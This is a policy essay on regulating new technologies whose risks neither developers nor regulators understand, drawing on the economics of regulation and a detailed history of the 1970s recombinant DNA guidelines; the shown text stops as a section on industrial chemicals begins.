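# Regulating when developers understand a technology's risks no better than regulators

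## The usual theory of regulation and what shared ignorance changes

Governments control risky products by licensing them, setting standards, requiring tests, or making firms pay for the harm their products cause. All of these work better when somebody knows how dangerous the product is. Economists have mostly assumed that the firm knows and the regulator does not, which they call an information asymmetry. Under that assumption, the regulator's task is to get the knowledge from the firm.

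The assumption can fail for a new technology. When biologists began to recombine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, neither they nor anyone in government could say whether the results were dangerous. Chemical makers, offshore drillers, producers of nanomaterials and developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have since been in a similar position. Under this shared ignorance, neither the developer nor the regulator can say how likely or how large the harm is, even if the developer knows more facts about the product. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) draws the same contrast between a regulator who must get firms to reveal what they know and one who faces firms that do not know either.

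### A firm that knows and a regulator that does not

The modern theory began with monopolies. A railway or a power grid often has no competitor, so a regulator controls its prices. The right price depends on the firm's costs, which the firm knows better than the regulator does. An older method let the firm earn a set rate of return on its capital. This gave the firm little reason to economise, because it could pass higher costs on to customers.

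Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked what a regulator should do if it has to rely on the firm's own report of its costs. In their solution, both the price and the subsidy depend on the report, and the regulator sets them so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying. The firm in this model cannot change its costs. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole introduced a model in which managers can reduce them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, gives the simplest version as C = β − e, where C is the production cost, β is the firm's inherent cost level, and e is its manager's effort to cut costs. The regulator sees C but not β or e, so it cannot tell whether a low cost comes from the manager's effort or from a low inherent cost level.

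In his prize lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) explains the solution through two familiar contracts. The firm's net return is a − bC, where a is a fixed fee, C is the cost of the job, and b is the share of that cost the firm bears. In a cost-plus contract, b = 0 and the regulator reimburses whatever the firm spends, while in a fixed-price contract, b = 1 and the firm keeps every dollar it saves. A fixed price draws out the most effort, but it has to be high enough to keep an inefficient firm in business. If a job costs an efficient firm 60 and an inefficient one 100, a single fixed price that both will accept must be at least 100, which gives the efficient firm a profit of at least 40.

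So the regulator offers a menu of contracts and lets the firm choose. An efficient firm takes the fixed price and an inefficient one takes the protection of cost-plus, so the choice reveals which kind of firm it is. Because an efficient firm could pose as an inefficient one, the regulator must let it earn enough extra profit to make honesty at least as rewarding. Economists call this extra profit an information rent. The ideal menu contains a range of contracts, but the Academy cites a 2003 result by Rogerson that two of them, full reimbursement and a fixed price, can capture at least three quarters of the gain under certain assumptions about costs and effort. The theory also fits some of the evidence. American telephone companies under price caps charged less on average and reported higher profits than those under cost-based regulation, although efficient companies may have sought out the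 caps.

Many regulators cannot pay or charge the firms they oversee. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reworked Baron and Myerson's problem without such payments and found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best available policy. When regulation is repeated, a firm that reveals low costs this year can expect a tighter contract next year, so it has reason to hide them. Laffont and Tirole proved in 1988 that a regulator limited to short-term contracts cannot induce every type of firm to reveal its costs at the start. A firm has a similar reason to withhold bad news about the safety of its product.

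Firms' efforts to protect their rents can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation may end up benefiting producers. Tirole and Laffont modelled how this could happen when a government agency sometimes discovers that a firm's costs are low. To keep the discovery quiet, the firm will offer favours worth up to the rent it would otherwise lose, such as a well-paid job. In the words of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014), the agency "becomes the firm's advocate". One remedy is to move the contracts closer to cost-plus. The government accepts some waste in exchange for a smaller rent, so the firm has less reason to hide its low costs.

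This kind of capture requires a secret shared by the firm and the agency, and there is no such secret while nobody knows the risk. Firms can still offer regulators jobs, though, and an agency that has to learn about a technology from the only people who build it may come to share their view of it without being bribed.

The same reasoning applies to accidents as well as costs. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability, which makes firms pay for harm afterwards, with safety rules, which bind them beforehand. It lists four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. When the firm knows more about the risk, liability has an advantage because it leaves safety decisions to the firm.

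### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Regulators can lack knowledge to different degrees. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) adapts this distinction for regulators. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as when an activity kills one participant in 100,000. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the outcomes. Sunstein also describes bounded uncertainty, which falls between risk and uncertainty. In these cases, analysts can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%.

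Many economists doubt that uncertainty in Knight's sense exists, since a person can always name a probability if pressed. Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but the number would carry almost no information, and nobody would act on it.

Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, adds a further category, ambiguity, where experts disagree about which harms and benefits count, or about whether to ask "is this safe?" or "is this worse than what we have now?" He objects that official advice describes all of these conditions as risk. He compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none, yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and a minister could have used them to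 justify almost any ranking of coal, nuclear and other technologies. His example of ignorance is the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists recognised, late, that they were damaging the ozone layer. Better estimates of known hazards would not have helped, because this one had not yet been identified.

### A worked example

In a simple example, many firms each make one new product. Every product yields a benefit of 40, all of which goes to the firm. Seven in ten products are safe, with an expected harm of 10 each. The other three in ten are dangerous, with an expected harm of 100 each. A safe product therefore brings society a net benefit of 30, and a dangerous one a net loss of 60.

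Suppose first that each firm knows whether its product is safe or dangerous, and that the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes. Safe firms go ahead and dangerous ones stop. The regulator doesn't need to know which products are dangerous, and the average value per product is 0.7 × 30 = 21. Liability weakens, however, when firms cannot pay in full or may escape a lawsuit. Shavell (1984) shows this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* and concludes that using liability together with regulation is generally better than using either alone. If no firm in this example could pay more than 20, a firm with a dangerous product would still sell it, because it would collect 40 and pay only 20.

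If firms are again fully liable but no one knows which products are good, each firm expects harm of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 and a profit of 3, so it goes ahead. The firms still pay for the damage, but their choices no longer separate the good products from the bad.

A menu does no better, because it sorts firms only when they prefer different options, and firms with identical beliefs and prospects have the same preferences. Suppose the regulator offers a payment of 1 to any firm that withdraws its product. If firms knew their type, the safe ones would sell and keep their 30, while the dangerous ones would withdraw and take the 1. Firms that don't know their type all expect 3 from selling, so they all sell. If the payment rises to 5, they all withdraw.

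A perfect test would restore the average value to 21. The alternative is worth 3, so the test is worth up to 18 per product.

| Situation | Safe products | Dangerous products | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms know their type, full liability | Sold | Withheld | 21 |
| Nobody knows, all go ahead | Sold | Sold | 3 |
| Nobody knows, the regulator bans all | Withheld | Withheld | 0 |
| Perfect test at a cost of 10 | Sold | Withheld | 11 |

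The example assumes everyone knows that the chance of danger is 0.3. In Knight's terms, the parties face a risk, and the only thing they don't know is which products are dangerous. In real cases of shared ignorance, they usually know less. Suppose experts will say only that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.4. The expected value of selling everything then ranges from a gain of 12 to a loss of 6 per product, and the regulator cannot tell whether permission or a ban is better.

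The case for testing is more robust. Compared with selling everything, testing saves 60 on each dangerous product, or 12 to 24 per product on average. Compared with a ban, it gains 30 on each safe product, or 18 to 24 per product on average. A test that costs less than 12 is therefore worth running anywhere in the range, whichever policy it replaces. This is a form of what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis, in which a regulator acts without probabilities because the conclusion holds across the whole range.

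Even a perfect test can't resolve ignorance in the full sense, because someone has to know what to test for. A laboratory could have tested halogenated hydrocarbons for toxicity for decades without learning anything about their effect on the ozone layer.

### Who finds out, who pays, and what happens meanwhile

When a firm understands its technology's risks, the regulator has to work out how to get it to disclose what it knows. But if neither of them understands the risks, the regulator has to ask who will research them, who will pay for that research, and what firms may do in the meantime.

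The firm is often best placed to do the research, since it has the product, the equipment and the people who understand both, but it also has a stake in the result. A public agency or a university has less of a stake, but also less access to the product, equipment and expertise. Joint research, which regulator and industry fund, direct or carry out together, is one compromise. Who does the research also matters because a firm that tests in private ends the shared ignorance only for itself, and so again knows more than the regulator. If the most it can ever pay is 20, a firm that learns its product is dangerous does best to sell it without disclosing the danger.

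Whether a firm will pay for a test depends on the same limits on its liability. Under full liability, the firm in the example would buy the test itself because it would gain the test's full value of 18. If its liability were capped at 20, it would sell the product whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing to it, though still worth 18 to society if somebody acted on the finding. When one study would serve a whole industry, each firm also has a reason to wait for another to commission it.

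Deciding what to allow in the meantime raises the control dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, too little is known about a technology to choose the right rules. Later, when the harm is visible, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Genus and Stirling point out that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect Collingridge's remedies. He recommended making decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than trying harder to predict. He advised keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing designs that still perform tolerably when the forecasts behind them fail.

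Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety policy, treats knowledge and control as varying separately. A new factory process may emit an old pollutant, in which case regulators understand the harm even though the technology is new. With nuclear power and civil aviation, rare accidents were poorly understood, but a small number of competent operators could build in many layers of protection. The hard cases include harms that work through a mechanism nobody had identified, as with ozone, and technologies so broad and loosely defined that they are hard to target with a rule. The article's examples of the latter include nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

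Sunstein notes that ignorance may turn into uncertainty over time, and uncertainty into risk, which is a reason to delay regulation. But delay can let serious harm continue, and a regulator that waits because it lacks information can't work out how much harm waiting will do. The same problem arises in the example, where allowing all sales while the test runs brings an expected gain of 3 per product if the chance of danger is 0.3, and an expected loss of 6 if it is 0.4.

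### Ignorance of the risk and ignorance of the facts

Often nobody knows how dangerous a new technology is, even when its developer knows almost everything else about it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, describes the consequences of an early technology as either not well known or "known only by those closely involved in development work". The same product can present both situations. Its maker may be unable to say whether it causes cancer in thirty years, but can certainly say what the product contains, which tests it ran, what the results were, and who has been buying it.

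Such facts have value even when the firm cannot interpret them. In the earlier example of products with a 0.3 chance of danger, suppose that half come from a process that makes danger unlikely (0.1) and half from one that makes it likely (0.5). Each firm knows which process it uses but has no idea that it matters. The regulator has learned that it matters from many firms' accident records, but doesn't know which firms use which process. Unless they share what they know, both can only use the average risk, and every firm sells, for an average net value of 3 per product. If the firms report their processes, products from the first are sold and are worth 21 each on average, while products from the second, which would lose 15 each on average, are not sold. The average across the whole group rises to 10.5 without any new testing.

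The older theory still holds for facts of this kind. Someone at the firm knows them, so the regulator can require disclosure, inspect the records and punish false statements. It can also expect the firm to resist if disclosure threatens its profits. A developer may honestly say that it cannot estimate the danger of its product while withholding most of what a regulator would need to start estimating it.

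## Recombinant DNA: rules written before the hazard was known, 1971–1984

The biologists who first combined DNA from different organisms did not know how dangerous the results might be, but they hid less about their work than most firms do. Nearly all of them worked in universities or research institutes on public money, and they earned credit for discoveries by publishing first. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funded most of the research, could therefore find out what they were doing. In 1974 the scientists suspended some of their own experiments, and in 1976 NIH issued rules for the rest, although nobody had yet seen a recombinant organism harm anyone.

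Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources outside a living cell. Usually one piece is a gene of interest and the other is a vector, which can carry the gene into a host cell. The host is often a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The vector may be a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separate from their chromosome, or a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.

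### A planned experiment and a telephone call

Molecular biologists of the 1960s often handled viruses on open benches and drew cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that many had received only basic instruction in handling dangerous germs. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued its rules, so his histories are insider accounts.

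In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, his graduate student, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, so the bacteria would copy them for study. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Millions of people had received the virus in contaminated early polio vaccines, with no visible effect on cancer rates.

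Mertz described her plan that June at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) shows that she already knew the arguments about genetic engineering from her student days at MIT and had weighed the possible hazards against the benefits for cancer research. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was more alarmed, and he telephoned Berg on June 28. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might settle in laboratory workers and spread. Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and by the autumn he had postponed that part of the work.

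Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was meanwhile trying to impose precautions of his own. He had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce by themselves. When other laboratories asked for samples, he wanted them to acknowledge the possible hazard in writing and agree to safeguards. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis he could force him to hand over the viruses. NIH eventually adopted the written agreement, but Fredrickson notes that some of the researchers who signed it did not comply.

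In January 1973, about 100 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known laboratory virus had caused cancer in people. By then, however, joining DNA had become much easier. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA, leaving ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the method that summer at a conference in New Hampshire, where two scientists asked for a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and also voted to publish their request.

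### The moratorium and Asilomar

The Academy asked Berg for help. In April 1974 he met six other scientists for a day at MIT, and in July they and several other signatories published a letter. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they could better judge the hazards or prevent the molecules from spreading. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The signatories also advised caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial vectors, and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting.

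Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but scientists appear to have observed it everywhere, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They did worry about whose work it would stop. Cohen, a plasmid specialist, learned that the MIT group had included nobody from his field. By one account, he threatened to write his own letter before Berg invited him to sign theirs.

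The international meeting took place at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, most of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended. Panels on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms had prepared recommendations. Participants soon suspected that strangers would restrict their fields unfairly.

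Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the plasmid panel which of its members had experience with organisms that can cause epidemics. The members admitted they probably had too little. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had brought experimental evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid panel's report also discussed how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb it.

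Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued that scientists should use bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an approach that became known as biological containment. Some phage specialists designed a safer phage that night. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and the powers of workplace regulators. Fredrickson thinks the panel made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own.

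The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, which said that most experiments could resume with safeguards matched to their likely hazard and that a few should still wait. The participants approved it just before lunch, with four or five votes against. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted in favour, but only because he had not had time to consider all the issues and did not want to be wholly negative.

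NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. Over the following year it produced three drafts of its own. It published the second in July 1975, and most of the critics who wrote in thought it too lax, though others thought it too strict. That December the committee compared the drafts line by line and settled each item by a vote. After a public hearing, NIH issued the final Guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar statement, on June 23, 1976.

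### How the Guidelines worked

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had co-chaired the New Hampshire conference and helped to organise Asilomar, described the scheme in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Because the hazards were conjectural, containment was to start high and come down only when substantial new information justified it. Researchers also had to show that they could not get the same knowledge or practical benefit by conventional methods.

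There were four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was ordinary good practice on an open bench.
- P2 limited access while experiments were under way and required enclosed cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
- P3 required controlled entry, air that flowed into the laboratory from the corridor, and cabinets for all work with open vessels.
- P4 required a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air, like those for the most dangerous known germs.

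Biological containment had three levels for K-12. At EK1, researchers used the ordinary strain, which does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut, with vectors that rarely move to other bacteria. At EK2, they used deliberately weakened strains or vectors, such as bacteria made sensitive to bile or dependent on special nutrients. Tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Singer mentions accidents involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If each accident released a thousand, it would take 100,000 accidents to expect a single survivor at EK2. EK3 had the same requirements as EK2, but researchers also had to confirm the weakness in animals.

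The combination of levels depended mainly on the source of the foreign DNA. The table gives the original requirements for some experiments in *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
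| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Suppose a researcher wanted to isolate a chicken gene. She might do what biologists call a shotgun experiment, cutting up all the bird's DNA and inserting the fragments into bacteria. The mixture could contain unknown harmful genes, so she would need a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain. She would then pick out the bacteria carrying the gene she wanted and grow a clone, or population of identical cells. If she could show that the clone contained no harmful genes, she could ask NIH for permission to continue at P2 and EK1. If she instead purified the gene to at least 99% before inserting it, and had evidence that the purified DNA contained no harmful genes, she could start one step lower on either scale, at P2 and EK2 or at P3 and EK1.

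DNA from primates needed more containment because it might include genes that worked in people, or viruses that could infect them. The other factors NIH listed included whether the host or vector could survive outdoors and whether it could pass its DNA to other organisms.

The rules forbade some experiments at any level of containment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or from tumour viruses of moderate risk, clone genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, or release recombinant organisms into the environment. They could not make plant diseases more virulent or more widely infectious. They also could not give microbes drug resistance that the microbes did not acquire naturally, if this might undermine medical or agricultural treatment. Cultures larger than 10 litres needed special permission if the organisms were known to make harmful products.

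Nobody had measured the hazards that the containment levels were meant to match. In Sunstein's terms, the committee faced uncertainty, because it could describe how an experiment might go wrong but could not assign probabilities. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) says that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". It supports that judgment with the argument that foreign genes would usually slow a bacterium's growth, so escaped recombinants should die out. In one calculation, a new organism makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural competitor. If the competitor divides every hour, the new organism falls to one part in a million in about eight days. But the statement also notes that a gene for antibiotic resistance could help its host survive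 wherever people use the antibiotic.

Each scientist had to assess the hazard of an experiment, a committee at the scientist's institution certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked both. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. The first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but the rules never had the force of law (Congressional Research Service, 1982). British officials instead wrote minimum rules that they expected to develop case by case, and these did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

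### Two and a half years without revision

In April 1976, the Federation of American Scientists reported that many scientists, including supporters of the proposed Guidelines, feared the Guidelines would harden into regulations that were difficult to amend. Something close to this happened. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the rules clearly needed revision within six months but then stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

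The Guidelines called for a review every year but did not say how NIH should change them. Fredrickson had wanted to avoid the formal procedures of a regulatory agency so that the rules could keep up with the science. But without a procedure, every proposed change led to a dispute about how to make it. Even small changes to a project needed NIH approval, partly because the scientists themselves had not wanted local committees second-guessing their experiments. Although the Guidelines were formally provisional, they lacked the ease of correction that Collingridge proposed as a remedy for the control dilemma.

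Politics made the rules harder to revise. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other places held their own hearings. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. Opponents also argued over the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NIH had issued its rules before finishing the assessment because it thought delay would leave laboratories less safe. Berg was by then spending much of his time on the controversy, and in 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations magazine.

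The committee began revising the rules in January 1977. NIH published one proposal that September and held a hearing in December, then published another proposal in July 1978 and held another hearing in September. The new rules took effect on January 2, 1979.

### Asking the specialists in infection

In June 1977, NIH brought infectious disease specialists and molecular biologists together in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether a foreign gene could make K-12 cause an epidemic. To do so, the bacterium would have to establish itself in the gut, do harm there, and pass from person to person. K-12 had lived in laboratories since scientists cultured it from a patient in the 1920s, and no longer colonised a healthy human gut. The specialists concluded that adding a gene or two would not give it all the abilities it lacked.

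Virologists meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that viral DNA cloned in E. coli K-12 was unlikely to be more dangerous than the virus itself, and in most cases should be less dangerous. Their conclusion undermined the original scheme, which required more containment for some cloned viral DNA than for the whole virus.

The Falmouth conclusion drew on much that was already known in 1975, but specialists in infection had too small a part in writing the rules. Fredrickson says the molecular biologists would surely have involved them if they could have started again. The developers and the regulator were both ignorant of the risks, but these specialists knew part of the answer.

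### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH directly tested one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying the cloned DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Because mice are easily infected, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an infection if the bacteria could cause one.

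The experiment fell under the last row of the table above. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice researchers could clone animal virus DNA only at P4, which few laboratories could provide. People working with ordinary polyoma virus needed only the equivalent of P2. Opponents also went to court in May 1977 to block the study, and the judge did not rule against them until March 1978. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson calls it a paradox that the rules agreed at Asilomar "hobbled determination of the actual risks".

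The team inserted polyoma DNA into plasmids and into the DNA of a phage, and grew both in K-12. They fed or injected mice with the products and then looked for signs of polyoma infection. The results appeared in *Science* in 1979. Neither live bacteria carrying the recombinant plasmids nor the intact plasmids themselves infected any mice. Phage DNA that contained two copies of the viral DNA end to end did cause infection. This arrangement includes an unbroken copy of the virus's circular genome, which can separate from the phage DNA inside a mouse cell. Even so, the virus itself was at least ten million times as infectious as this phage DNA.

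Rosenberg and Simon, also writing in 1979, found the results less reassuring. They argued that the experiments had confirmed that the feared route existed, because the phage result showed that viral DNA copied in bacteria could still infect an animal. They also objected to generalizing from one virus and one kind of host. Defenders of the research replied that if laboratories could safely handle the polyoma virus itself at P2, it made little sense to require P4 for a form of its DNA that was ten million times less infectious.

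The reply is persuasive on the danger of cloning viral DNA in K-12, since the clone was less infectious than a virus that laboratories already handled. But it doesn't answer the objection about generalising, because a bacterium that makes a toxin or a hormone could harm its host without causing a viral infection, and a study of polyoma could not detect that harm. For those dangers, the case for relaxing the rules rested more on the reasoning at Falmouth and on years of laboratory work without known harm.

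### Relaxing the rules

The first major relaxation took effect in January 1979, before the polyoma papers were published. The advisory committee may already have known the results, since Rowe was a member, but the changes had been proposed in 1977 and resulted more from the specialists' reassessment. NIH exempted many experiments that it now considered harmless and lowered the containment requirements for others. Unlike the 1976 version, the new rules included a procedure for continually revising them, or even abolishing them. Research institutions began to take over some of the decisions.

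Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, also took over the appointment of the committee's members and increased the number who were not scientists. The wider membership did not stop the relaxation. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that containment requirements fell rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 most oversight had ended, and local institutions handled what remained.

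In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar were among those who proposed abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee but relaxed the rules further. The committee proved useful when researchers began to plan gene transfer into patients. In late 1984, a working group under Walters started drafting questions that researchers proposing such work would have to answer.

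### Disputes over what Asilomar showed

In the usual account, scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, paused their work, adopted strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. Around the 25th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that people generally regarded the meeting and its guidelines as a success. Walters estimates that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most.

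The absence of harm is weak evidence for this account, because it would be expected both if the rules had prevented accidents and if there had been nothing to prevent. For the same reason, it does not show that the precautions were foolish. Fredrickson argues that judgments of the conference should ignore both the absence of harm and the later benefits, since the participants could not have known about either. Given what they knew, a short pause and a cautious start seem reasonable. The weaker decisions were to consult so few specialists in infection and to write rules with no procedure for changing them.

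Critics have also objected that NIH both promoted the research and policed it. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held $1,439,676 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects, and Harvard's researchers $528,627. It argued that people with so much at stake could not be expected to act mainly in the public interest. Scientists in the field wrote much of the rules. David Hogness, who chaired the group that produced the first draft, had been working on recombinant fruit-fly DNA.

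The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson saw no need for a new regulator because researchers already accepted central decisions by panels of NIH experts. NIH also controlled research grants, so it could impose a penalty that researchers feared. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation. NIH restricted his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years. Walters thinks the arrangement worked, but says there are good theoretical reasons to separate oversight from funding in future. The financial interest did not stop the scientists from calling for the moratorium or NIH from tightening the Asilomar rules. It may have had more influence on the relaxation of the rules, which both the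 scientists' interests and the new evidence favoured.

Companies did not depend on NIH grants, so NIH had little power over them. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals voluntarily, and Califano asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over private research. Company submissions also brought back the older problem of information asymmetry. NIH had limited ability to protect trade secrets, and the committee, which had worked in public, had to decide whether to meet in private.

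Yi's article, published in 2025 for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, shows that commercial interests were involved earlier than the usual account suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar. Berg already knew about the effort to patent it. Stanford claimed that owning the patent would help it make others use the technique safely. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and cites the race to clone the insulin gene, in which a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. The promise of a commercial prize therefore weakened compliance even at a university, where NIH had influence through its funding.

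Another criticism concerns what the scientists chose to discuss. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and asked them to extend the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The group's *Dealing With Experts* says that the gravest threat probably lay in the technology's eventual uses rather than in laboratory accidents. In its impact statement, NIH acknowledged that changing human heredity raised serious moral and social questions, but it left them for other forums because the Guidelines dealt with safety.

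In his 1982 history of the controversy, Sheldon Krimsky faulted the choice of participants, the limits on discussion, the handling of dissent and the lack of public involvement. He suggested inviting nominations from organisations concerned with infectious disease and occupational health, and asking environmental groups for their expertise. The polyoma and Falmouth episodes support the first suggestion, since specialists in infection supplied much of the missing knowledge. But Krimsky conceded that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. The 150 participants barely agreed on containment in four days, so they probably could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering too.

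The historian Susan Wright doubted that the scientific reassessment was as neutral as it looked. She argued that the meetings of 1977 and 1978 concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and that officials then treated a reassuring answer as if it covered the other hazards, including those to laboratory workers. She also stressed the pressure from scientific competition and the growing industry. Her criticism does not overturn the findings on K-12, but it does mean that how quickly the rules were relaxed does not by itself show how much scientists had learned.

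### Why this ignorance was cheap to reduce

Scientists could test many of the dangers on a small scale. They could use a few mice in a sealed laboratory to find out whether cloned viral DNA caused infection, and they did not have to wait decades for the answer, as they might with a slow-developing cancer. The virus was probably harmless to people, so even a containment failure would have done little damage. A 2026 trial similarly observed a feared step under controlled conditions, by testing whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology.

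Most researchers also used the same host, *E. coli* K-12. Findings about it therefore applied to a large share of the experiments under way, and NIH could relax the rules for many projects at once. Much of the relevant evidence already existed, because bacteriologists had studied K-12 for decades and contaminated polio vaccine had accidentally exposed millions of people to SV40.

The government funded the studies, so nobody had to wait for a rival to pay for them. NIH's own scientists did the polyoma experiments and published the results.

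The strict initial rules gave researchers a reason to find out how dangerous their experiments were, a reason that a firm with capped liability may lack. Under the Guidelines, scientists without evidence that an experiment was safe had to use a scarce high-containment laboratory or give up the experiment, and reassuring evidence would remove that restriction. Once the rules had been relaxed, scientists had less reason to look for new dangers. The incentive also depended on a regulator that could change its rules when the evidence arrived, and NIH took two years to do so.

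These advantages were weaker outside the laboratory. A microbe designed to break down an oil spill, a possible use mentioned in NIH's impact statement, would have to survive in the open, so its makers could not protect the public by making it too weak to live there. They could learn little from experiments with mice and K-12 about how it would spread or what it would displace.

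## Chemicals and air pollution: who pays to find out, 1976–2016

Under the 1976 NIH Guidelines, scientists needed evidence that an experiment was safe before they could move it to an ordinary laboratory. That same year, Congress took the opposite approach to industrial chemicals. Companies could sell most of them untested, and the government had to justify any demand for tests, so a lack of safety evidence rarely delayed sales.

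The Toxic Substances Control Act covers most industrial chemicals, while separate laws cover drugs, pesticides and food additives. Congress began debating it in 1971. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, both industry and environmental groups objected, and the bill passed after a long stalemate, when members agreed to several compromises in an election year. The Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers it, broad authority to gather information and require tests.

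### Evidence needed to obtain evidence

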